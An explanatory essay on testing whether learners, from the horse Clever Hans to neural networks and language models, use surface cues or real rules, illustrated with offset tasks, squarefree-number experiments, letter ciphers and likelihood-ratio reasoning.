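# Surface Cues or the Real Rule: Testing Learners with Shifted and Transformed Tasks

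## Surface cues, rules and the weakness of ordinary tests

A learner, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, can give right answers without having found the rule that generates them. It may instead be using some other feature that is correlated with the right answer. An ordinary test often cannot distinguish the two cases, because the feature is correlated with the right answer in the test as well. Psychologists and computer scientists therefore change the task so that the rule still gives correct answers but the feature does not, and then measure how the score changes.

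The standard historical example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. Visitors asked a question, and Hans tapped out the answer with a forefoot. He also seemed to read, know the calendar and name musical notes. By 1904 thousands of people had watched him, including experienced horse trainers, and nobody had found a regular signal. He answered strangers while his owner, Mr. von Osten, was away, which made a trick seem unlikely. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no intentional help from the questioner.

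The psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, described the experiments that settled the matter that autumn. His main change was that in some trials the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals that nobody else present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the numeral. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated every sum knowing the result, he got 29 of 31.

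So the answers came from the questioner, and Pfungst next looked for the channel. He fitted Hans with large blinders and compared trials in which the horse could see the questioner with trials in which he could not. Hans was right in 89% of the first group and 6% of the second. He wore the blinders in both, so discomfort cannot explain the gap. (Smaller blinders had given muddier results, since Hans strained to look round them, and Pfungst suspected that this was how a Berlin newspaper came to report that the horse could still answer with blinders on.)

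The signal was an almost invisible movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up, and he stopped. Pfungst could then produce wrong answers at will. He asked for 3 plus 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results.

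The earlier exhibitions had included many different problems and, by the summer of 1904, many different questioners. But these questioners knew the answers, and those who got correct replies made the same head movement. More problems and more questioners like these could only add cases in which the arithmetic and the head movement indicated the same answer.

### A cue and a rule that never disagree

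The same difficulty arises for anything that learns from examples, and a few terms help describe it. A *learner* is anything that learns a way of answering, such as Hans, a pupil or a program. Its *training data* are the examples it learns from, each an input paired with the correct answer. The *target function*, f, generates those answers, so f(x) is the correct answer to the input x. The *intended rule* is the function the tester wants the learner to have found, which in most experiments is f. A *surface cue* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. For Hans, the intended rule was arithmetic and the surface cue was the questioner's head movement, which has no effect on what 3 plus 4 equals. A *held-out test* uses new items from the same source as the training items.

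*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a deliberately constructed case. The researchers kept only positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that do not. A model trained on this set learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance was mentioned. The intended rule was to judge whether the reviewer liked the place. Four invented reviews that follow the same pattern show the problem.

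| Set | Review | Answer from the cue (does it mention ambiance?) | Answer from the rule (did the reviewer like it?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "Warm ambiance and a superb risotto." | Positive | Positive |
| Training | "The soup came cold, twice." | Negative | Negative |
| Held-out | "We loved the ambiance and the staff." | Positive | Positive |
| Held-out | "Overpriced, and we waited an hour." | Negative | Negative |

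Both ways of answering score 100% on the training and held-out items, and a thousand more reviews from the same filtered source would leave them tied. A review of the kind the filter removed would separate them. For example, for "Gloomy ambiance, and the fish was off", the cue gives "positive" and the rule gives "negative". The researchers had 4,279 such counter-examples for testing.

A held-out test still catches memorisation, because a learner that had merely memorised the two training reviews would score lower on new ones. It does not detect reliance on a cue that runs through the whole source.

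### Shortcuts and intended solutions

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general scheme in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Only some of the rules a learner could follow fit the training data, and only some of those also work on a held-out test. Rules that fit the training data but fail the held-out test are cases of overfitting, where the learner has relied on accidents of the particular training items. Of the rules that pass, only some keep working on data that differ systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule that fails at this last stage a *shortcut*, and one that still performs as intended the *intended solution*. They call the held-out items "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed, meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training items) and the systematically different ones "out-of-distribution".

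Their toy example uses a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs match the answers in the training data. The network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data. The network could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules also pass a held-out test. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had been going by position.

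Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the position rule was wrong. The experimenters preferred shape, but a network cannot infer that preference from examples in which shape and position always agree. The learner's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken the position shortcut on the same data.

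The scheme also needs some care over what "different data" means, because a changed test rules out only the cues that the change disrupts. Suppose another network had kept its accuracy when the shapes moved. It might be using shape, but it might equally be counting white pixels, because a star has the same number in every corner. Only a change of size would reveal the pixel counting. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend tests that most current models fail. This is a sensible way to direct effort, but a collection of tests chosen this way will exaggerate how often learners depend on cues.

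The same problem has other names. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "spurious correlations" for those between labels and nonessential features, such as an image's background. "Clever Hans effect" is also common. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined an early case, an image classifier of a type now long out of date. It had excellent test accuracy, but it recognized horses mainly by a source tag that happened to appear in their pictures.

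### Held-out scores in current systems

The problem persists in much larger systems. The clearest recent demonstration involves a *language model*, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines as a neural network trained to predict the next word or word-fragment in a text. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test it scored higher than all the frontier models in the comparison, which could use the images, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It did this without learning to read X-rays, by using information in the wording of the questions and the structure of the question set.

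That result is easy to interpret because the model was deliberately given no images and so could not use the intended rule. A high score is harder to interpret when the model does receive the images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested 13 configurations of openly available models on six sets of medical image questions. Average accuracy was 62.63% with everything supplied, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. Random guessing would score between 17% and 25% on the three sets for which they highlight the largest gaps. Most of the score is therefore available without the image, but this does not show that a model ignores the image when it has one, as both Wang and colleagues and Asadi and colleagues note.

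To test which cues the models were using, Wang and colleagues took 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They evened out the options while keeping the medical content and the correct answer, and average accuracy dropped by 6.58 percentage points. The extra errors came mostly from the reworded wrong options, which models chose 9.47 points more often, while they chose the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. This is decent evidence that the models were using length to choose answers, although the rewording may also have made those wrong options more plausible.

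Tests in mathematics have the same weakness. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that passes its held-out test because the training and test problems use the same standard forms and substitutions.

### Three kinds of change

A *transformed version* of a task is one that the tester makes by changing the original's inputs, answers or rule in a known way. Suppose the original task is to double a number. The target function is then f(x) = 2x, and the original answer for the input 7 is 14.

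The tester can change the inputs, as in moving the stars and moons. The simplest numerical change of this kind is the *input offset*, which replaces f(x) with f(x + c) for some constant c. With c = 5, the answer for 7 becomes f(12), or 24.

The tester can instead leave the inputs alone and change the answers. An *answer offset* adds a constant c to every answer, so f(x) becomes f(x) + c. With c = 5, the answer for 7 changes from 14 to 19.

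The tester can also change the rule itself by stating an unusual condition. In an *altered-rule task*, the learner might have to double numbers written in base 9, where the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. Doubling 7 still gives fourteen, which is one nine and five ones, so the correct answer is "15". Many papers call this a counterfactual task.

None of these changes helps if the surface cue still indicates the right answer. If von Osten had asked Hans for the sum of 3 and 4 plus ten more, he would have known that the answer was 17 and would presumably have raised his head at 17, so the horse would have passed an answer offset without doing any arithmetic. Pfungst's change worked because the questioner's movements no longer indicated the right answer. Even then, drawing a conclusion about the learner from a score requires further assumptions.

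What the learner receives along with the changed task also matters. A *fixed learner* gets no further training on the changed task, while a *retrained learner* first trains on new examples. With a language model, the tester can instead put a few solved examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and the model can often infer the task from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this does not change the model's parameters. These *in-context examples* therefore give a fixed learner information about the change without retraining it.

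Many language models also write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. This practice, known as chain of thought, often raises accuracy on problems with several steps. The written steps are further output from the same network, even though they look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues, whose paper popularised the method, left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) contrasts this caveat with the paper's confident title. Asadi and colleagues found a clear mismatch between the written steps and how models reached their answers. Models that had received no image still fluently described what it showed, then reasoned from their descriptions to the correct option.

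## What a transformed test can show, step by step

A score on a transformed version is a fact about the learner's answers. To get from there to a conclusion about the rule behind the answers, a tester needs four premises:

1. A learner that uses the intended rule would succeed on the transformed version.
2. A learner that uses the surface cue would fail on it.
3. The learner understood the change and can carry it out.
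4. No other cue still leads to the right answers.

If all four are true, a learner that passes has the rule and a learner that fails does not, but the two conclusions depend on different premises. To conclude that a learner that passed has the rule, the tester has to know that relying on the cue would have led to failure and that no other cue survived the change. To conclude that a learner that failed lacks the rule, the tester has to know that using the rule would have led to success and that the learner could cope with the change.

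The stars and moons example shows how most of these can go wrong. If the experimenters had pushed the shapes so far that half of each one left the picture, even a network that uses shape might fail. A failure would then not show that a network had missed the shape rule. If they had only moved stars from the top right to the bottom left, the position cue would still work, because stars appeared in both places during training. A pass would then not show whether the network used shape or position. If the number of white pixels still predicted the answer, a pass would rule out only the position cue.

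Understanding the changed conditions matters most when the tester changes the rule by instruction. A pupil who can double any number but has never heard of base 9 will write "14" for twice 7, when the answer key has "15". The tester can detect this problem with a *comprehension check*, an easier question about the changed conditions, such as which number comes after 8 in base 9 (it is "10"). Without such a check, a failure is hard to interpret, since learners that know a rule often fail to apply it under unfamiliar conditions.

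### How far a result shifts the odds

Few tests fully satisfy the premises, because learners who know the rule sometimes make mistakes and learners who know only the cue sometimes answer correctly by luck. It is therefore better to compare how probable the result is under each hypothesis by dividing one probability by the other, which gives the *likelihood ratio*.

Suppose a learner using the rule passes with probability 0.9 and a learner using the cue passes with probability 0.3. A pass then favours the rule by 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1. The two learners fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.7, so a failure favours the cue by 7 to 1.

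The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds the tester held before the test. A sceptic who started at 9 to 1 against the rule would be at 3 to 1 against it after a pass, which is a 25% probability that the learner has the rule. Someone who started at even odds would be at 75%, so the two can agree on the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the learner.

The same arithmetic can guide improvements to the test. If the tester finds a change after which the cue still works only 5% of the time, a pass favours the rule by 18 to 1. If clearer instructions raise the pass rate of learners with the rule from 90% to 98%, a failure favours the cue by 35 to 1. Testers can sometimes measure these rates instead of guessing them. The text-only chest X-ray model that Asadi and colleagues built had no access to the intended rule, so its score on a changed set of questions would estimate how often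 cues alone produce the right answer.

A third hypothesis is that the learner has the rule but cannot execute the change. Suppose such a learner fails with probability 0.9. A learner using the cue fails with probability 0.7, so a failure slightly favours the third hypothesis over the cue, by 9 to 7. Whether a failure counts for or against having the rule then depends on how common this inability is among learners that have it.

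| Share of learners with the rule that cannot execute the change | Chance that a learner with the rule fails | A failure favours the cue by | A pass favours the rule by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| One quarter | 0.3 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| One half | 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Three quarters | 0.7 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, the test gives no information about whether the learner has the rule. A comprehension check helps by removing learners that did not understand the change. If it reduced the share of unable learners from one half to one tenth, a failure would favour the cue by 3.9 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1. The check can restore the full 7 to 1 only if it removes all of them, and learners that answer an easy question correctly may still have trouble with a hard one.

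### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a stricter requirement for evidence in *Severe Testing* (2025). For data to support a claim, the claim must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is *severe*. An ordinary held-out test fails that condition when a cue appears throughout the source. Mayo calls such a case "bad evidence, no test" in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018).

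In the example above, a learner with only the cue fails with probability 0.7. If that cue were the only alternative to the rule, the test would have a 70% chance of exposing a false claim that the learner has the rule, which makes it moderately severe at best. But there are almost always other alternatives, and then a high likelihood ratio doesn't imply a severe test. In Mayo's illustration, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim by an infinite ratio. Yet it hardly tests the 90% figure, since you could also see a white swan if 30% or 60% of swans were white. Likewise, a pass on a transformed version can overwhelmingly favour the rule over one named cue without ruling out a dozen unnamed ones.

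Mayo's second complaint about relying on the ratio alone concerns hypotheses made up after seeing the results. Her example comes from the statistician Richard Royall. Someone shuffles an ordinary deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. This result has a probability of 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so the ratio favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Whatever card had come up, the ratio would have favoured a deck made up only of that card just as strongly. A tester with a long list of a learner's right and wrong answers has the same problem, because with enough features to choose from, one of them will separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

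Royall thought the 52 to 1 ratio correctly measured the evidence for the trick deck, and that anyone who still doubted it had low prior odds on a trick deck. Mayo replies that prior odds cannot explain the doubt, because the same hypothesis deserves less credit when someone fitted it to the data than when someone stated it beforehand. Both views lead to the same practical advice for transformed tests, which is to name the cue first and then test on new items. Pfungst did this when he set out to make Hans give wrong answers.

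A tester can guard against cues that nobody has thought of by using several transformations that disrupt different cues. Mayo distinguishes linked arguments, which collapse if one step fails, from convergent ones, in which separate lines of evidence check each other. The four premises form a linked argument, and a convergent one needs several transformations. Mayo's example is weighing herself before and after a trip. Three scales all showed a gain of at least 4 pounds, and all three registered the right amount when she picked up three one-pound books. It would be a strange coincidence if every scale were right for the books and wrong only for her. Repeating one transformation with more items helps much less, because a cue that survives it will survive in the new items too.

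In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues apply this standard to claims that neural networks resemble human minds. They argue that severity matters most for opaque models with many free parameters, since these can solve the same task in several ways. A post on Mayo's blog, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Error Statistics, 2026), describes one experiment in this line of work. People and networks learned to sort objects without being told that the category depended on how the parts were arranged. The experimenters then rearranged the same parts, for instance by putting the upper part below. People changed their classification but the networks did not, apparently because they had learned the parts, which were enough to get the training examples right.

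In a comment on the post, Bowers gives a more recent case. Centaur, a model that predicts people's behaviour in psychology experiments, did better than established cognitive models on withheld data in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and other researchers then changed the materials in a memory task. Centaur often repeated 256 digits correctly, while people can repeat back about 7. According to Bowers, *Nature* declined to publish the criticism, partly on the ground that nobody should expect the model to match people in extreme situations. The dispute is about whether the claim made for Centaur implies that it should match people on the changed task. The result refutes the claim that Centaur remembers the way people do, but not the narrower claim that it predicts behaviour in familiar experiments.

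### A worked example: squarefree numbers

A whole number is *squarefree* if no square above 1 divides it. For example, 10 is squarefree, but 18 is not because 9 divides it. Squarefree numbers are useful here because we can calculate exactly how well a cue performs before and after an offset.

Start with the share of all numbers that are squarefree. One number in four is a multiple of 4, so three quarters escape that square. One in nine is a multiple of 9, so eight ninths escape that one, and so on for the square of every prime. These events are independent in the long run, and the shares multiply:

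(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/25) × … = 6/π² ≈ 60.8%

No odd number is a multiple of 4, so the first factor drops out for odd numbers. Dividing 6/π² by 3/4 gives 8/π², or 81.1%. Half of the even numbers are multiples of 4, so the first factor becomes 1/2 and the share is 4/π², or 40.5%. Lowry-Duda (2025) reaches the same figures by a more general method in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*.

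A learner that answers "squarefree" for every odd number and "not squarefree" for every even one is correct for about 81.1% of odd numbers and about 59.5% of even ones (100 minus the 40.5% that are squarefree). Odd and even numbers are equally common, so its overall accuracy is the average, 70.3%.

The tester next applies an input offset and asks whether n + 1 is squarefree. Suppose the learner still answers "squarefree" when n is odd and "not squarefree" when n is even. When n is odd, n + 1 is even, so "squarefree" is right only 40.5% of the time. When n is even, n + 1 is odd, so "not squarefree" is right only 18.9% of the time. The average accuracy is 29.7%, which is 100% minus the rule's 70.3% accuracy on the original question, because adding 1 always switches odd and even.

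| | Odd n | Even n | All n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, "odd means squarefree" | 81.1% | 59.5% | 70.3% |
| Offset task, "odd means squarefree" | 40.5% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| Offset task, "even means squarefree" | 59.5% | 81.1% | 70.3% |

A learner that works out whether a number is squarefree but then flips 29.7% of its answers at random also scores 70.3% on the original task, so no number of ordinary test items would separate the two learners by their scores. On the offset task it still scores 70.3%, provided it understands the question. Twenty offset items are then usually enough to tell the two apart. A score of 14 out of 20, for example, favours the learner that uses the rule with random errors over the one that uses the unchanged cue by about 970 to 1.

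The example also shows why the premises matter. A learner that applies the rule perfectly but misses the change and keeps answering about n will score only about 43%, which is worse than guessing, since n and n + 1 are both squarefree about 32% of the time and both not squarefree about 11% of the time. Another learner might understand the change, add 1, and then check whether the result is odd, scoring 70.3% with the same superficial feature as before. The offset therefore exposes the cue only if the learner keeps applying it to the number it was shown.

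### Retraining brings the cue back

The last row of the table describes a learner retrained on new examples, each pairing a number n with the correct answer for n + 1. In these examples, even numbers are usually labeled "squarefree" and odd numbers "not squarefree". A learner that picks up such regularities will adopt the cue "even means squarefree", and its accuracy will return to 70.3%, the same as with the old cue, but it will be no closer to learning the rule.

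So an offset can be informative for a fixed learner, which cannot replace the broken cue, but may be uninformative for a retrained one. Any feature of n + 1 can be restated as a feature of n ("n + 1 is a multiple of 3" is the same as "n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3"), so the offset task has an equivalent for every cue in the original task.

### What transformers trained on this function learned

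Lowry-Duda trained small *transformers*, the type of neural network behind current language models, on this function. The networks had about 10 million parameters, and the training data were 1.8 million integers up to 10 trillion, each with its correct answer.

The main design choice was how to encode the inputs. A network that receives n directly soon learns to check for multiples of 4, 9 and 25. Recognising just the smallest squares gives about 96.7% accuracy, and more training leads to what Lowry-Duda, paraphrasing the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, calls "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding". To prevent this, Lowry-Duda replaced n with its remainders on division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For 25, the list begins 1, 1, 0 and ends with 25. The remainder on division by 2 shows whether n is even, but not whether 4 divides it. The whole list determines n,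 by the Chinese remainder theorem, but recovering n from it takes a lot of calculation.

The transformers nevertheless reached 70.64% on integers they had not seen, compared with 60.79% for always answering "squarefree". Someone who saw only this gain might have suspected that they were reconstructing n. Lowry-Duda tried several ways of checking:

- Given the remainders for 2 and 3 alone, a new model scored 70.1%.
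- Given the remainders for the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1223, new models did no better than chance.
- Asked to work out the remainder on division by 4 from the first hundred, models performed poorly.

The 70.1% is almost exactly the figure for the odd-or-even cue. Adding the remainder for 3 should not help, because it never changes the best guess. Odd numbers are more likely than not to be squarefree even when they are divisible by 3 (60.8%), and even numbers are less likely than not to be squarefree even when they are not divisible by 3 (45.6%). Lowry-Duda calculates that using divisibility by the first 25 primes would raise the accuracy only to 70.34%. The full model's 70.64% is close to that, and its listed results cover only 20,000 numbers, so a gap this small could arise by chance.

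The full model used more than whether a number was odd or even, though. It recognised 78% of the squarefree numbers, while that cue alone would have found two thirds of them. Lowry-Duda explains both facts by pointing out that numbers that are not squarefree are usually divisible by a small square, and hence by a small prime, so the model learned to treat divisibility by small primes as evidence that a number is not squarefree.

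Lowry-Duda did not run the n + 1 test, but he later tested a trained model with a different change. In *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory* (2026), a talk about this work, he describes shuffling the remainders given to the model without retraining it. As long as the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 stayed in place, accuracy hardly changed. This is strong evidence about that model, because a learner that combined all the remainders to reconstruct n would have made many more errors. He calls the 70% guess "purely correlative" and independent of any true algorithm.

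The experiment with the second hundred primes avoids the trouble with retraining because there was no replacement cue of similar strength to learn. The remainders for these primes give no direct information about small primes, but they still determine every n in the range, so a network able to use the rule could have answered. Retrained models fell to chance. This may reflect the difficulty of the calculation, and it does not by itself show what the original model was doing, but it does show that networks of this kind did not find the rule once the easy cue was gone.

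A related task supports the same conclusion. The *Möbius function* gives 0 for a number that is not squarefree, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. A learner that could factor n would always answer correctly. Lowry-Duda's models reached 50.98% accuracy entirely by detecting which numbers were squarefree, and guessed between 1 and −1 for those. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. He proves that, as the number of primes grows, a broad class of simpler networks trained on such remainders will almost never predict the function appreciably better than always answering 0, unless training becomes impractically long or precise. These networks may still learn to detect squarefree numbers to some extent. The theorem does not cover transformers, but Pozdnyakov expects that they could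 not meaningfully learn the function either.

### Making a retrained learner informative

Retraining is often unavoidable, since a network that takes only numbers as input cannot receive the instruction "now answer for n + 1". Feeding it n + 1 in place of n would only give it another ordinary test item. Retraining can also help show why a system failed. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) briefly trained language systems on a few examples from specially constructed test sets that the systems had failed. Some sets then stopped being difficult, while others stayed hard. The researchers took quick recovery to suggest that the original training data had lacked the relevant cases, and lasting failure to suggest a weakness in the model.

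Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) objected in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a quick recovery might come from new surface cues in the test set itself, just as "even means squarefree" comes from the offset examples. They therefore made the final test differ from the retraining examples in a further, known way. They used BERT, a 2018 language model much less capable than today's leading ones, and sentences such as "There are 3 apples on the table", which implies that there are more than 2. After retraining on one range of numbers, the model failed to carry the skill over to other ranges, a failure that retraining and testing on the same range could have hidden.

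Retraining the learner on the n + 1 task with only odd values of n, then testing it on even ones, would repair the squarefree test in the same way. The learner would have no chance to learn to answer "squarefree" whenever n is even. Most answers in its new examples are "not squarefree", and a learner that always gives that answer will score 18.9% on the even values. A learner that has the rule and has worked out the offset will be as accurate as before.

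In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for newer models by retraining a model on a very small set of examples and observing how it extrapolates. Many rules can fit a small set, so the extrapolation reflects tendencies the model had before retraining. Their main experiment used a transformer that had learned to predict the orbits of simulated planets, including planets in solar systems it had not seen. They retrained it on a few examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If it had been using Newton's laws to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples to predict the forces accurately. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them did not resemble Newton's law and varied with the sample of solar systems.

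To judge such results, Vafa and colleagues compare the model with an "oracle", a learner that receives the true physical state directly and then sees the same few examples. This addresses the worry that there were too few examples for any learner to succeed. It does less to rule out the third hypothesis in the table of odds, because a model might contain something like Newton's laws but be unable to apply them after a brief retraining. Their results from the board game Othello make it more plausible that the models rely on a simpler feature. Retrained Othello models tended to give the same answer for positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed, and the original training had rewarded them for predicting legal next moves.

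## Adding a constant to the answer

If the question is 6 × 7, an answer offset of 5 changes the correct answer from 42 to 47. This disrupts cues that point directly to a particular answer. A pupil who recites a memorised 42, or copies it from the original answer sheet, will now be wrong. Favouring familiar or round numbers stops working too. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the language model GPT-4, when asked to count the letters in a list, answered 30 for both a list of 30 letters and a list of 29. Anyone who tried only the list of 30 would think it could count. If the tester asks for the count plus 7, the right answer for that list becomes 37, which a learner that favours round numbers is unlikely to give. An offset of 10 would be a poor choice because 40 is also round.

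This preference can account for nearly all of a model's score. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, gave a small model, Llama 3 8B, lists of 1 to 100 identical letters to count. It did well when the length was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, and scored 0% on most other lengths. Most numbers up to 100 never appeared among its answers.

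A surface cue still works after a constant c is added to the correct answer if the learner can work out its usual answer and then add c. A pupil who remembers that 6 times 7 is 42 can add 5 as easily as one who did the multiplication. A learner that estimates answers from some feature of the question can also add c to its estimate, and its error will stay the same.

### Retraining absorbs the constant

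Write h(x) for the learner's answer to the input x. Its squared error is (h(x) − f(x))², the square of the gap between its answer and the correct one. Now add c to both:

((h(x) + c) − (f(x) + c))² = (h(x) − f(x))²

The constant cancels for every x and every h, so if some h fits the original task to a given accuracy, h + c fits the offset task to the same accuracy. A learner with an adjustable constant can reach h + c by changing only that constant.

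Suppose the target function is x² and the learner can only fit a straight line. For the inputs 0 to 4, the line with the smallest average squared error is 4x − 2. When the tester adds 5 to every answer and retrains the learner, the best line becomes 4x + 3.

| x | x² | 4x − 2 | Error | x² + 5 | 4x + 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
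| 2 | 4 | 6 | +2 | 9 | 11 | +2 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | +1 | 14 | 15 | +1 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | −2 | 21 | 19 | −2 |

The average squared error is 2.8 both times. The slope stays at 4 because it depends on how the answers vary around their average, and adding 5 to all of them moves the average without changing the variation. As with the retrained squarefree learner, the score recovers without any progress towards the rule. (A line forced through zero has no adjustable constant, so its score would change. But the change would reflect the missing constant, and would say nothing about whether the learner had found the rule.)

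Testing a fixed learner without giving it the offset is no more informative, because it fails whether or not it learned to square. The old line 4x − 2 has an average squared error of 27.8 on the new answers, which is the original 2.8 plus 5². A learner that squares perfectly has an error of 25, all of it from the added 5.

An answer offset can therefore be useful only with a fixed learner that can find out about the constant, such as a language model whose prompt includes the constant or examples.

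### Familiar and unfamiliar functions

McCoy and colleagues expected language models to do better on tasks that appear often in internet text, because most of their training consists of predicting such text. They tested this in 2023 with pairs of tasks, one common and the other rare but no more complex. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest.

In one pair of linear functions, the common one was (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one was (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. GPT-4 got 33% right on the common function and 0% on the rare one. For x = 328, it correctly gave 622.4 for the common function but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the rare one.

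This task changes the slope as well as the constant, so it is not a pure answer offset. At x = 328, the new slope lowers the answer by 131.2 and the new constant lowers it by 1. A pure offset test would have compared (9/5)x + 32 with (9/5)x + 31, whose answer at x = 328 is 621.4. GPT-4 may have failed because it had little practice at multiplying by 7/5, so the result is almost no evidence of how it would have handled a changed constant alone.

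The experiment is better evidence that familiar answers do not explain the gap. Fahrenheit temperatures might be more familiar as numbers than the answers to the rare function, so McCoy and colleagues chose different inputs for the two functions to make the correct answers the same. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the common function and still 0% on the rare one, while the smaller GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%. These scores are consistent with GPT-4 remembering pairs of temperatures, which often appear side by side in text written for an international audience, or with it having a practised way of doing the conversion.

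### Letter ciphers

The same researchers also used shift ciphers, which come closer to a pure offset. A shift cipher moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places, so that with a shift of 1 "cat" becomes "dbu". To decode the message, the reader moves each letter back again. If the letters have the numbers 0 to 25, decoding with a shift of k means subtracting k, and going from a back round to z where necessary. Changing the shift from 3 to 2 therefore adds 1 to every answer. (It is equally an input offset, because adding 1 before subtracting k has the same effect as adding 1 afterwards.)

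McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to use, showed them an example, and used the same 100 sentences as the correct answers for every shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with each remaining shift. A learner that counted back through the alphabet should find a shift of 2 at least as easy as a shift of 3. The three shifts GPT-4 did well on were the most common in a large collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for a first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

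The wrong answers were often fluent English with no connection to the message. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), a later version of the work with five models, McCoy, Yao and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be, that is the question", followed by more of Hamlet's speech. They also changed one word in ordinary sentences to an unlikely but grammatical one. GPT-4 restored the likelier sentence more often than it gave the correct one. In one case it wrote that names "were changed for security reasons", when the correct word was "chanted".

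A model can even work out the right letters and then write a more familiar word. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 decoded a word one letter at a time as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, and then answered "infield". Telling the model not to rely on prior knowledge greatly improved its performance on some such tasks. So did a little retraining, even on answers that were not in the retraining examples. These results suggest that the model already had much of the information it needed, and that familiar answers interfered.

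Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, give the clearest reason to doubt that the cipher failures come from ignorance of the rule. Without intermediate steps, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When it was shown how to decode a word letter by letter, its accuracy averaged 32% over all 25 shifts. When the same problem used numbers instead of letters, so that GPT-4 had to apply the shift by arithmetic, its accuracy was nearly perfect. GPT-4 could therefore apply an arbitrary constant to each item in a list, but it often failed to do so when the items were letters.

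The errors in the letter version suggest a mixture of calculation and memory. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again between 20 and 25. This pattern would be expected if the learner occasionally slipped at each step and sometimes took the shorter route, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward 1. But accuracy jumped at 13, which suggests memory, because 13 is equally far in both directions and should be the hardest shift to calculate. Familiar answers still helped, with accuracy ranging from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the decoded word was.

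### Newer models on the same tasks

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on the common and rare task pairs, including the two linear functions. It scored about the same on both tasks in each pair, and it wrote almost the same amount of hidden working for the two linear functions. GPT-4's complete failure on the rare function therefore did not show a lasting limit of language models.

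Two scores near 100% can look similar even when one task is harder, because neither score has room to rise. When McCoy and colleagues made the ciphers harder by using less probable sentences, o1 did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Its overall cipher accuracy fell from 92% on the most probable sentences to 47% on the least probable. Even where it scored equally well on both shifts, it used far more reasoning for the rarer shift of 12.

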